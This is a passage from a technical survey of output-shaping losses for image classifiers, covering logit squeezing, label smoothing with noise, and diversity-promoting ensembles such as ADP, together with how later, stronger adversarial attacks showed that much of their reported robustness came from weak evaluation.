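$$L = -\ln p_y + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k^2$$

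Setting the derivatives to zero gives $z_y = (1-p_y)/\lambda$ for the true class and $z_j = -p_j/\lambda$ for each wrong class. The wrong classes all satisfy the same equation, so their logits are equal, and a larger $\lambda$ brings every logit closer to zero. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, the output that minimises the loss has a confidence of 0.33 and a logit gap of 1.49. Label smoothing gives the same values when α is about 0.74. Unlike label smoothing, squeezing also penalises adding the same number to every logit, which doesn't change the probabilities.

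Kannan and colleagues added random noise to the training images for both logit squeezing and clean logit pairing. On MNIST, squeezing left 86.4% accuracy under 40-step PGD at a bound of 0.3, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, clean logit pairing left 39.1% at a bound of 12/255, compared with 44.4% for adversarial training. Both methods take less computation than adversarial training, and they did slightly better than it against transferred adversarial examples on both datasets. Kannan and colleagues hoped such methods would lead to defences that were "essentially free".

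Small logits alone can't explain robustness, because dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't change which inputs fool the classifier. Kanai and colleagues tested whether small logits are enough by putting a tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, just before softmax. Cross-entropy then has its minimum where the inputs to tanh are infinitely large, even though the logits are bounded. The networks had small logits but were still easy to attack when the inputs to tanh were large. They concluded that small logits are not sufficient for robustness, and left open why penalising them sometimes seems to help.

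### Adversarial label smoothing

Goibert and Dohmatob apply the min-max idea of adversarial training to the labels. A hypothetical adversary may move a share α of the target away from the true class, and chooses the new label that raises the loss most. The worst choice is always to give the whole share to the class with the smallest logit, so no search is needed. The loss then equals cross-entropy with the original label plus α times the gap between the true class's logit and the smallest logit.

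The cat picture has logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog, 1 for ship and 0 for truck. Adversarial label smoothing with α = 0.1 sets a target of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for truck, the least likely class. Training raises the truck logit until another class becomes the least likely, and the 0.1 then moves to that class. The logits of the wrong classes therefore tend to become equal, starting with the lowest.

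Second-best label smoothing gives the probability taken from the true class to the runner-up. This narrows the smallest logit gap, which an attacker would usually try to close, so the gap ratio gives little reason to expect it to help. Boltzmann label smoothing divides that probability among the wrong classes, giving more to the unlikely ones. Goibert and Dohmatob preferred the adversarial and Boltzmann versions, but found that neither differed much from standard smoothing.

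They report that all the versions made networks more robust than ordinary training did and often matched adversarial training, but the evidence is thin. Their fixed-bound attacks were FGSM and the basic iterative method, neither of which uses a random start. The adversarial training baseline used only three-step PGD examples. For two of their networks, they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with too few iterations, and they admit in a footnote that more iterations "would have broken the models". Even FGSM defeated a small CIFAR-10 network, whose best accuracy with any of the smoothing methods was 16.0% at a bound of 0.05.

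They argue that smoothing protects the classifier by reducing the gradient gap. But their version of the linear estimate replaces the logit gap with 1, so it leaves out the quantity that smoothing is certain to shrink.

### What Gaussian noise adds

Shafahi and colleagues found that label smoothing and logit squeezing did not make an MNIST network more robust by themselves, but helped greatly when combined with Gaussian noise on the training images. The noise, used only during training, adds an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each pixel value. The table shows accuracy under 40-step PGD with a random start and a bound of 0.3, where β is the weight of the squeezing penalty.

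| Training on MNIST | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, α = 0.2, no noise | 99.36% | 0.00% |
| Squeezing, β = 2, no noise | 64.14% | 0.00% |
| Noise only, σ = 0.5 | 99.09% | 11.24% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2, with noise, σ = 0.5 | 99.20% | 76.81% |
| Squeezing, β = 2, with noise, σ = 0.5 | 99.21% | 79.13% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95, with noise, σ = 0.3, longer training | 99.25% | 83.60% |
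| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.20% |

The squeezed network without noise also had trouble learning the digits. Too much squeezing can ruin training even with noise. At β = 10 and σ = 0.5, the network had 12.93% clean accuracy after 400,000 training steps.

Shafahi and colleagues used their linear estimate to find out what the noise contributed. Smoothing alone reduced the gradient gap, but it reduced the logit gap at least as much, so the ratio between them fell slightly. Adding noise to smoothing reduced the gradient gap much further. The logit gradients became smaller, and those of the true and wrong classes pointed in more similar directions. Squeezing with noise shrank the gradients without aligning them and widened the logit gap. Noise alone widened the logit gap and reduced the gradient gap a little.

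Training on noisy copies of each image also applies the loss to points around it. Without noise, the logits may be flat only at the images themselves, as Jin and colleagues found with the entropy penalty. Shafahi and colleagues found that a little noise helped most against FGSM and that more noise helped against iterative attacks and random starts, which fits this explanation.

But the noise is random, and in an image with thousands of pixel values, a random change hardly ever points in the worst direction, which is the one an attacker searches for. Training on noise therefore doesn't replace the inner maximisation of adversarial training. Doubling σ from 20 to 40 on the 0–255 scale also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.94% to 87.97% with α = 0.2.

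### The CIFAR-10 results of Shafahi and colleagues

On CIFAR-10, the methods that needed less compute appeared to beat adversarial training. The table shows accuracy at a perturbation bound of 8/255. Both PGD attacks used 20 steps and a random start.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | FGSM | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on a margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing, β = 10, σ = 20 | 92.68% | 76.37% | 52.55% | 48.78% |
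| Squeezing, β = 10, σ = 30 | 90.49% | 72.08% | 52.30% | 49.73% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95, σ = 30 | 90.70% | 64.77% | 53.93% | 40.68% |
| Adversarial training | 87.25% | 56.22% | 45.84% | 46.90% |

Squeezing with the smaller amount of noise beat adversarial training in every column, by 5.4 points on clean images and 6.7 under PGD on cross-entropy. The smoothed network had the highest accuracy against that attack, but its accuracy fell another 13 points when the attack used a different loss. The same change raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only one point. Since each attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, the smoothed network's is at most 40.68%, which puts it behind adversarial training.

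With α = 0.95, the target for the true class is 0.145, and the formula gives a logit gap of 0.42. These networks classify over 90% of the test images correctly even though training pushes them towards a nearly uniform output.

Shafahi and colleagues attacked the squeezed network with σ = 30 more thoroughly. They increased the number of steps on the margin loss:

| Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 49.73% |
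| 40 | 45.33% |
| 100 | 42.36% |
| 400 | 41.58% |
| 1,000 | 40.94% |

Most of the drop came within the first 100 steps. The final figure is already below the 44.04% that Croce and Hein measured with AutoAttack on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their network is less robust to such long attacks than an adversarially trained one. They argue that it still has higher clean accuracy, trains faster, and does better against one-step attacks and transferred examples. Against seven-step PGD examples from a public adversarially trained network, the three networks in the table kept 67% to 71% accuracy, compared with about 64% for adversarial training.

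They reply to the charge of gradient masking with the restarts, extra steps and unbounded attack described earlier, and with plots of the loss around eight test images. The plots look smooth, and the loss rises along the gradient direction but hardly changes along a random one. This shows that the gradient is useful near those images. The plots can't show whether PGD reaches the highest loss in the box, because they cover only two dimensions and the box has 3,072. The evaluation also tested restarts and extra steps separately. The restart test used 20-step attacks on cross-entropy, and the table of extra steps includes no restarts.

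One network in the appendix's full results shows two warning signs. With α = 0.9 and σ = 30, it had 90.59% clean accuracy and 33.89% accuracy under 20-step PGD, but only 2.04% under one-step FGSM and about 10% on transferred examples. Networks with slightly different settings don't show this pattern, so it could be due to a failed run or an error in the table.

On CIFAR-100, squeezing with noise gave 70.21% clean accuracy and 30.91% under 20-step PGD, compared with 67.94% and 17.08% for adversarial training. The baseline was weak because it was trained with only two-step PGD. When the attack was increased from 7 to 200 steps, the squeezed network's accuracy fell 11 points, from 37.08% to 26.00%, while the adversarially trained network's fell by fewer than four.

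### Many restarts and larger steps

Mosbach and colleagues tested logit squeezing and clean logit pairing in 2018. Kannan and colleagues had not released the networks they trained with these methods, so Mosbach's group trained its own, adding Gaussian noise as recommended. They searched over the attack's step size and number of steps, then restarted the best attack up to 10,000 times per image on MNIST, with a perturbation bound of 0.3, and 100 times on CIFAR-10, with a bound of 16/255. Each test used 1,000 images.

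| Training | Clean | PGD, default settings | PGD, larger and more steps | The same with many starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
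| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 65.7% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing appears more robust than adversarial training under the default attack but less robust under the strongest one. The largest single change to the MNIST attack was an increase in step size from 2.55 to 50 on the 0–255 scale, so that two steps could reach the edge of the perturbation box from the original image. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of 10,000 attack runs on single images and found that, for some images, only a few starting points led to adversarial examples.

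On Tiny ImageNet, the attacks aimed at a randomly chosen label. A network trained with logit squeezing had 12.8% accuracy under the default attack and 0.8% under the strongest. An ordinarily trained network had 0.4% under the strongest attack, so squeezing added almost no robustness against it.

These results don't transfer directly to the networks of Shafahi and colleagues, which were larger on CIFAR-10 and faced a bound half the size. The case for transferring them is stronger on MNIST, where Shafahi and colleagues also trained a squeezed network with a weight of 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the values that Mosbach and colleagues used. The two papers scale the penalty differently, but the networks had nearly the same accuracy under 40-step PGD, 72.44% and 70.6%. Against 10,000 restarts, the network of Shafahi and colleagues would probably have done about as badly as that of Mosbach and colleagues.

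As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a retest of the exact networks from Shafahi and colleagues. Their own attack reduces the accuracy of the best-studied CIFAR-10 network to 40.94%, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere at or below that figure.

### Diversified starting points

Fu and colleagues tested label smoothing without noise on a WideResNet, a large convolutional network. They chose α = 0.9 because it gave the highest accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. Smoothing markedly affected that accuracy only above about α = 0.3, so the mild values developers normally use to improve clean accuracy would do little even against this weak attack.

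The smoothed network had already shown one sign of trouble, with higher accuracy under 20 steps of PGD than under 10. Fu and colleagues then tried newer attacks at a bound of 8/255:

| Attack | Smoothed network | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| MultiTargeted, 18 starts | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
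| PGD with 20 diversified starts | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD, transferred from an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

Output Diversified Initialization was the most damaging attack. Before each run, it picks a random direction for the logits and changes the image to move them that way. This gives PGD starting points with more varied outputs than ordinary random starts, which are spread evenly over pixel space but may all produce similar outputs, especially on a network with almost flat logits. The attack lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by about two points.

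Fu and colleagues label the Auto-PGD column "AA", for AutoAttack, but they ran only one of AutoAttack's four components, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. Running all four would leave a robust accuracy of at most 6.86%, and the diversified starts had already put the upper bound at 0.15%.

The transferred examples in the last row also fooled the smoothed network far more often than the white-box PGD attack did. An attacker who knew nothing about that network could have fooled it on over 90% of images by using examples made to fool an ordinary network. This weakens Fu and colleagues' case for using label smoothing where a developer needs a low level of defence quickly.

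The starting point also mattered a lot for the Carlini–Wagner attack. This version limited the total length of the change rather than the largest change to any pixel. The smoothed network kept 37.83% accuracy when the search started from the original image, but only 8.49% when it started from a black image. The adversarially trained network's accuracy differed by one percentage point between the two starting points.

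### Results from attacks without gradients

Kanai and colleagues present the best evidence that some of the robustness is real. They argue that if label smoothing and logit squeezing only make gradients misleading, attacks that don't use gradients should succeed. They trained networks without noise or adversarial examples and ran Square Attack, the random search from AutoAttack, with up to 5,000 queries per image. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

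| Training | ResNet-18 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Squeezing | 20.1% | 30.2% |
| Smoothing | 27.6% | 38.4% |
| Adversarial training | 54.5% | 59.7% |

The same attack defeated the ordinary networks almost completely, so smoothing and squeezing clearly made the random search harder. However, an adversarial example may exist even if the search doesn't find one within 5,000 queries. A loss surface with many small peaks can hinder both random search and PGD. Similarly, Mosbach and colleagues found that SPSA left their squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy, while PGD with many restarts reduced it to 5.0%.

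Kanai and colleagues also trained a network at each of five penalty weights and, for each attack, reported the network that did best. A developer has to choose one weight before knowing which attack will come. The results are therefore good evidence of resistance to a limited number of queries, but they don't conflict with the near-zero figure that Fu and colleagues found for white-box attacks on a similar network.

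### Tests from 2025

Little recent work tests these losses on images. *DeepTrust* (2025) applies a method related to label smoothing to Android malware detectors. The method mixes the true labels with a random forest's predictions, so it resembles distillation more than smoothing towards a uniform distribution. Replacing 10% or 20% of the label in this way made the detectors more robust to changes in an app's features, while larger shares made them less robust.

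Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained image classifiers at a high temperature and tested them at a temperature of 1, which is distillation without the extra network. A ResNet-50 trained at a temperature of 100 had 95.05% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 94.29% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The second figure is far higher than that of any adversarially trained network in this literature.

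Accuracy under PGD jumps from 0.56% at a training temperature of 10 to 91.09% at 30, probably because of rounding. A ten-class network that is 99% confident at temperature $T$ has a logit gap of about $6.8T$ before the logits are divided by $T$. The logits are not divided at test time, so each wrong class has a probability of about $e^{-6.8T}$. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability to zero once the gap exceeds about 104, which leaves PGD without a gradient. The gap would be about 68 at a temperature of 10 and 204 at 30, so PGD would have a gradient only at the lower temperature.

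Xuan and colleagues ran all the attacks at a temperature of 1 because they believed this kept the gradients at full strength. They claim better robustness only against untargeted attacks. Under a Carlini–Wagner attack with the same bound, the network trained at a temperature of 100 had 37.32% accuracy and the ordinary network 19.19%. But PGD had reduced the ordinary network to 0%, so this Carlini–Wagner attack also missed many adversarial examples. Dividing the logits by a constant before running PGD should restore the gradient, as it did for the network of Atzmon and colleagues.

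## Ensembles trained to disagree about the wrong classes

The losses described so far shape the output of a single network, and most make the probabilities of its wrong classes more equal. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) train several networks at once and push each to distribute probability unevenly among the wrong classes, in a different way from the others. The networks form an ensemble, which averages their output distributions and picks the class with the highest average.

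Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, explain why this might help. An attacker usually has to fool several members of an ensemble at once, which limits the changes to the image that will work. But networks trained in the ordinary way on the same data tend to have the same weaknesses, so averaging them gives little protection. Both groups therefore add a term to the loss that makes the members differ. Pang and colleagues aim for "ensemble diversity", meaning disagreement between networks, whereas Wang and colleagues use "diversity" for the unevenness of a single output.

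### Disagreement as a volume

Pang and colleagues leave the true class out of their measure, because members that disagreed about the right answer would make the ensemble less accurate. For one image, with K classes and M members, the calculation has four steps:

1. Remove the true class's probability from each member's output, leaving K − 1 numbers.
2. Divide these numbers by the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a vector of length 1.
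3. Treat the M vectors as the edges of a slanted box and compute its squared volume, $D$.
4. Average the members' complete outputs and compute the entropy of that average, $H(\bar p)$.

The training loss is then

$$L = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln p_y^{(m)} - \alpha H(\bar p) - \beta \ln D$$

The last two terms together form the adaptive diversity promoting regulariser, or ADP. The squared volume is 1 when all the vectors are at right angles to each other and 0 when any two coincide. For three vectors whose pairwise dot products are $a$, $b$ and $c$, it equals $1 + 2abc - a^2 - b^2 - c^2$.

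Suppose three networks classify the cat picture, and each gives the cat a probability of 0.7. The table lists the probabilities of dog, ship and truck, in that order, for four possible ensembles.

| Ensemble | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same runner-up | 0.2, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.2, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.2, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.2, 0.05, 0.05 | 0 |
| Every member flat | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 |
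| Different runners-up | 0.2, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.2, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 |
| No overlap | 0.3, 0, 0 | 0, 0.3, 0 | 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 |

In the third ensemble, dividing member 1's numbers by their length, 0.212, gives the vector (0.943, 0.236, 0.236). The dot product of any two members' vectors is 0.5, so $D = 1 + 0.25 - 0.75 = 0.5$.

The last three ensembles have the same flat average, with an entropy of 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the first. An ensemble can therefore be flat as a whole while each member is uneven. But flattening every member separately conflicts with ADP, because it makes the vectors coincide, and $-\ln D$ then grows without limit.

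Suppose an attack makes member 1 assign probability 1 to dog for an image of a cat and leaves the other two members unchanged. In the first ensemble, cat and dog then tie at an average of 0.467. In the third, cat still leads by 0.467 to 0.367, because the other two members assign less probability to dog than in the first.

ADP is vulnerable because it relies on the other members' outputs staying the same when an attack changes one member's output. It acts on the outputs for unmodified training images, and it doesn't prevent a single change to the pixels from raising the dog logit in all three networks. A white-box attacker can search for such a change by following the gradient of the averaged output.

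### Why the entropy term is needed

The volume depends only on the directions of the vectors, since step 2 discards their lengths. Cross-entropy can therefore shrink the wrong-class probabilities towards zero without affecting the volume. Pang and colleagues prove that with α = 0, the ideal output for every member is full confidence in the true class, just as it is without a regulariser.

With the entropy term alone (β = 0), the ideal average is flat, and all members have the same confidence in the true class. That confidence satisfies

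$$\frac{1}{p_y} = \frac{\alpha}{M} \ln \frac{(K-1)\,p_y}{1-p_y}$$

The same condition applies to a single network trained with the entropy penalty of Pereyra and colleagues at a weight of α/M. With ten classes, three members and α = 2, the setting Pang and colleagues used, the solution is a confidence of 0.59. So ADP softens the output considerably as well as making the members disagree.

Adding the volume term keeps this average but divides the wrong classes among the members. In the ideal case, each of the three networks gives 0.137 to three of the nine wrong classes and nothing to the other six, so the average gives every wrong class 0.046. The regulariser is called adaptive because this division can change from image to image. The division also weakens the individual networks, since the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the true class and the most likely wrong class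 is only 1.45 for each member, compared with 2.55 for the average.

### Results under ten-step attacks

Pang and colleagues trained ensembles of three ResNet-20s, which are small convolutional networks. Their iterative attacks took ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation bound. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at bounds of 0.01 and 0.02, or about 2.5 and 5 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Attack | Ordinary ensemble | Entropy term only | Full ADP |
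|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 93.22% | 93.26% | 93.44% |
| FGSM, 0.02 | 36.5% | 57.4% | 61.7% |
| Basic iterative, 0.01 | 18.5% | 44.0% | 46.6% |
| Basic iterative, 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.2% | 31.0% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 23.4% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| PGD, 0.02 | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |

The ensemble's clean accuracy rose slightly even though its members got worse. Their individual error rates rose from 8.3–8.7% to 9.3–9.9%. On CIFAR-100, the members' error rates rose by three to five percentage points, while the ensemble's fell from 30.35% to 29.80%.

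Most of the apparent robustness came from the entropy term, which accounted for 20 of the 25 points gained under PGD at 0.01. The volume term accounted for the other five. Jin and colleagues later found that an entropy penalty on a single network did well against ten steps of PGD but badly against 40, which makes these results less convincing.

The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-100, where accuracy under PGD at 0.01 rose from 11.7% to 18.3%. Pang and colleagues say this is because each wrong class gets a tiny probability when there are 100 classes, which makes the regulariser numerically hard to train. They suggest training at a high temperature and testing at a temperature of 1. The same procedure probably masked the gradients of Xuan and colleagues' network.

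On MNIST, a random start made the attack much more damaging. At a bound of 0.15, the ADP ensemble had 73.6% accuracy under the basic iterative method and 41.0% under PGD, which adds the random start. Chen and colleagues' MNIST results for Guided Complement Entropy show the same pattern.

### From 48% to zero

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues retested the ADP ensemble using Pang and colleagues' released code and trained weights. They expected ordinary gradient attacks to work, because nothing in the regulariser is designed to block gradients. They also found some of the reported figures surprisingly high. Under the basic iterative method at 0.02, the ensemble had scored 31.0%, against 27.8% for an ensemble with PGD adversarial training, though under PGD it had scored lower, 30.4% against 32.8%. They suspected that ten steps had been too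 few for the attacks to converge.

They attacked the ensemble at a bound of 0.01, making the attack stronger at each stage:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD with the original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeated runs of that attack | 0% |

More than 250 steps made no further difference. Unlike PGD, the Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already gets wrong, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. This makes it useful where the gradients near the original image are misleading.

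The ensemble's final accuracy was zero at a bound less than a third of the customary 8/255, so it has no meaningful robustness. The same paper broke two other ensemble defences. One assigned each network a different two-way grouping of the classes, and its accuracy at a bound of 0.031 fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. The other combined networks with different numerical precision, and 100 steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 1.5%.

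### Diversity in gradients and features

Other ensemble methods try more directly to make the members' weaknesses differ. Kariyappa and Qureshi's gradient alignment loss (GAL) penalises members whose loss gradients with respect to the pixels point in similar directions. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) diversifies the members' internal features. It alters images until one member's hidden layers produce features like those of other images, then trains the other members to give the altered images their original labels.

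Kariyappa and Qureshi designed GAL to defend against transferred examples and tested it only on those. For an ensemble of five ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, GAL raised accuracy under the most damaging transferred attack at 0.03 from 8.6% to 50.0%, but lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%.

Yang and colleagues compared these methods with ADP and adversarial training, using three ResNet-20s in every ensemble. Their white-box attack was 50-step PGD with five random starts. For the transferred attacks, they used ordinary ensembles to make 30 altered versions of each image, and counted the image as correct only if none of the 30 fooled the ensemble being tested. The training times are for 200 passes through CIFAR-10 on one graphics card.

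| Ensemble | Training time | Clean | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.03 | Transferred, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 h | 93.9% | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP | 2.0 h | 92.8% | 9.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GAL | 7.5 h | 88.3% | 9.3% | 0% | 39.8% |
| DVERGE | 10.5 h | 91.3% | 37.4% | 2.2% | 51.0% |
| Adversarial training | 11.5 h | 77.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% | 73.2% |

ADP needs by far the least computation of the defences, but at a perturbation of 0.03, which is close to 8/255, it did no better than an ordinary ensemble. Adding members hardly helped, and an eight-member ensemble reached only 12.7% accuracy at 0.01. At 0.02, the eight-member ensemble had higher accuracy under the white-box attack (4.9%) than under the transferred one (0.4%), which Yang and colleagues took as a hint of masked gradients.

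The two groups report different effects of ADP on training time and clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues measured an increase from 204 to 227 seconds per pass with five members, or about 11%, while Yang and colleagues found that training time doubled with three. Neither group explains the gap, which may be due to differences in software and hardware. Yang and colleagues also found a small loss of clean accuracy, whereas Pang and colleagues found a small gain. The regulariser may not have caused the loss, because Yang and colleagues used different optimisers for ADP and the ordinary ensemble.

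DVERGE was much more robust than ADP at small bounds, but it uses PGD to alter the images during training, so it took only about 9% less time than adversarial training. It helps most against transferred attacks. Only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one DVERGE member also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. But when the attacker built the examples on a separate DVERGE ensemble, accuracy at a bound of 0.03 fell from 51.0% to 23.8%.

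ADP was supposed to reduce this transfer between members. The 60% to 70% figure shows that networks can rank the wrong classes differently on a clean image and still misclassify it after the same changes. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) attacked the individual members of ADP and DVERGE ensembles and found that none was robust, so the robustness of such an ensemble depends entirely on attacks failing to transfer.

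Differences between gradients aren't enough to stop attacks from transferring either. *TRS* (2021) bounds how often an attack transfers between two networks, based on how similar their gradients are. The bounds are tighter when the gradients change slowly from point to point. If the loss surfaces curve sharply, two gradients at right angles at the original image may point the same way a short distance away.

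The experiments in *TRS* fit this explanation. With three variants of the method on CIFAR-10, 50 steps of PGD at 0.01 gave these results:

- Penalising only the similarity of the gradients left 0.0% accuracy.
- Also penalising the size of the gradients at the training images raised it to 15.7%.
- Penalising the largest gradients in a box around each image instead raised it to 50.5%.

The last variant is the full method, which needs a PGD search during training to find those largest gradients. Even so, accuracy fell to 15.1% at a bound of 0.02. In the same tests, ADP's accuracy was 9.0% at 0.01 and 0.1% at 0.02, close to what Yang and colleagues had measured. On MNIST at 0.1, ADP's accuracy was 4.5% under 50-step PGD, whereas Pang and colleagues had reported 82.8% under ten-step PGD.

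Smoothness and diversity can also conflict. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) lowered the Lipschitz constant of ensemble members, a bound on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Each member became more robust, but the members became more alike, and attacks transferred between them more often.

### AutoAttack results from 2025

Recent AutoAttack results for these methods come from ensembles that also use adversarial training. *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 0.031. It also introduces collaborative ensemble adversarial training, which gives extra weight to images on which the other members disagree.

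| Method, with adversarial training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.19% | 45.98% | 36.05% |
| GAL | 79.64% | 42.56% | 34.70% |
| TRS | 80.38% | 45.74% | 39.06% |
| DVERGE | 85.38% | 48.72% | 44.27% |
| Collaborative training | 85.74% | 59.25% | 51.75% |

These figures don't conflict with the zero from the earlier retest, since adversarial training could account for all of ADP's 36.05%. The main comparison has no row for adversarial training alone, so it doesn't show whether ADP helped or hurt. ADP's accuracy was 9.9 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, a larger drop than for any other method, so PGD still appears to overestimate its robustness. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack was 15.81% for ADP and 27.72% for collaborative training.

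AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of ensembles too. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) used a stronger attack, designed for the defence, to show that an ensemble that had scored well against AutoAttack was not highly robust. Unbounded attacks on the ensemble had also produced images with recognisable features of the target class, as they do on robust networks, which suggested that gradient masking might not be a concern.

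Some newer work avoids the problem by reporting certified accuracy, which counts only the inputs for which a mathematical guarantee covers every change within the bound. *CEAR* (2026) reports it for an ensemble whose training is meant to diversify the members and smooth their decision boundaries.

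## Output-shape terms inside adversarial training

When an ensemble uses both ADP and adversarial training, its accuracy under attack doesn't show how much ADP contributes. To find out what an output-shape term adds, researchers have to compare adversarially trained networks that differ only in that term, under an attack stronger than the PGD used in training.

### Shaping the output at the attacked image

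For each training image $x$, the combined methods first run an attack to find an adversarial example $x'$. Most of them then update the weights to lower a sum of this kind:

$$L(\theta, x', y) + \beta\, R\big(p(x')\big)$$

Here $R$ is the output-shape term, $p(x')$ is the output distribution for the altered image, and β is a weight.

A term on clean images may flatten the logits only at those images, as Jin and colleagues found with the entropy penalty. Moving the term from $x$ to $x'$ addresses this weakness by applying it at a point the attacker can reach, often at the edge of the box.

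Adversarial training also gives a flattening term more wrong-class probability to flatten. By the end of ordinary training, the true class has most of the probability on most training images, so little is left for the wrong classes. An attack often gives one wrong class a large probability, which the term can reduce.

However, an output-shape term still controls the output only at the points that the training attack finds. If the term makes the loss harder for PGD to maximise, the training examples become weaker and the network learns less from them. The same difficulty makes the network appear more robust when it is tested with PGD.

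### Guided Complement Entropy in PGD training

Chen, Liang and colleagues tried the simplest combination, running the training attack on cross-entropy as usual and then updating the weights with Guided Complement Entropy (α = 1/3). They kept cross-entropy for the attack because they believed PGD on cross-entropy had been proved optimal among gradient attacks, although Mądry and colleagues had only conjectured something similar.

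The table shows accuracy under PGD, with 100 steps on MNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Bound | Cross-entropy | Guided Complement Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 83.67% | 83.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 41.50% | 41.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 12.93% | 13.16% |

The gain at 0.04 is 0.07 percentage points, or seven of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Chen, Liang and colleagues call the improvement noticeable, but they report no repeated runs, and a difference this small could easily be chance. In *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) trained each of their CIFAR-10 networks three times and found standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.18 points in accuracy under PGD on cross-entropy.

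Without adversarial training, the same loss had appeared to add 5.9 points at 0.04. PGD training may already supply whatever the loss contributed, or the earlier gain may have come from a weak attack. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also uses only PGD on cross-entropy as an attack and includes no clean accuracy for the adversarially trained networks.

### Two uses of a standard deviation

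Two later methods both add a standard deviation of the output probabilities to adversarial training, but they measure it around different centres. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Robustness and Generalization of Deep Neural Network*, measure how far the wrong classes lie from their own average, $\bar p = (1-p_y)/(K-1)$:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-2}\sum_{j \neq y}(p_j - \bar p)^2}$$

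Training lowers $s$, so it flattens the output. Fakorede and colleagues measure how far the wrong classes lie from the true class:

$$M = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq y}(p_j - p_y)^2}$$

Training raises $M$, which separates the true class from the others. The table gives both values for outputs A and B from the earlier sections, and for two outputs more typical of an image under attack.

| Output | True class | Wrong classes | Smallest logit gap | $s$ | $M$ |
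|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | one at 0.09, eight at 0.00125 | 2.30 | 0.030 | 0.889 |
| B (A flattened) | 0.90 | nine at 0.0111 | 4.39 | 0 | 0.889 |
| D | 0.50 | one at 0.40, eight at 0.0125 | 0.22 | 0.129 | 0.461 |
| E (D flattened) | 0.50 | nine at 0.0556 | 2.20 | 0 | 0.444 |

Flattening D into E makes the smallest logit gap ten times as large. It reduces $s$ to zero, as Yang's group intended, but it also slightly reduces $M$, which the other method tries to raise. Expanding the square shows why:

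$$M^2 = (p_y - \bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq y}(p_j - \bar p)^2$$

The first part is the squared gap between the true class and the average of the wrong classes. The second is $s^2$ with a slightly different divisor. The two methods therefore have opposite effects on the spread among the wrong classes.

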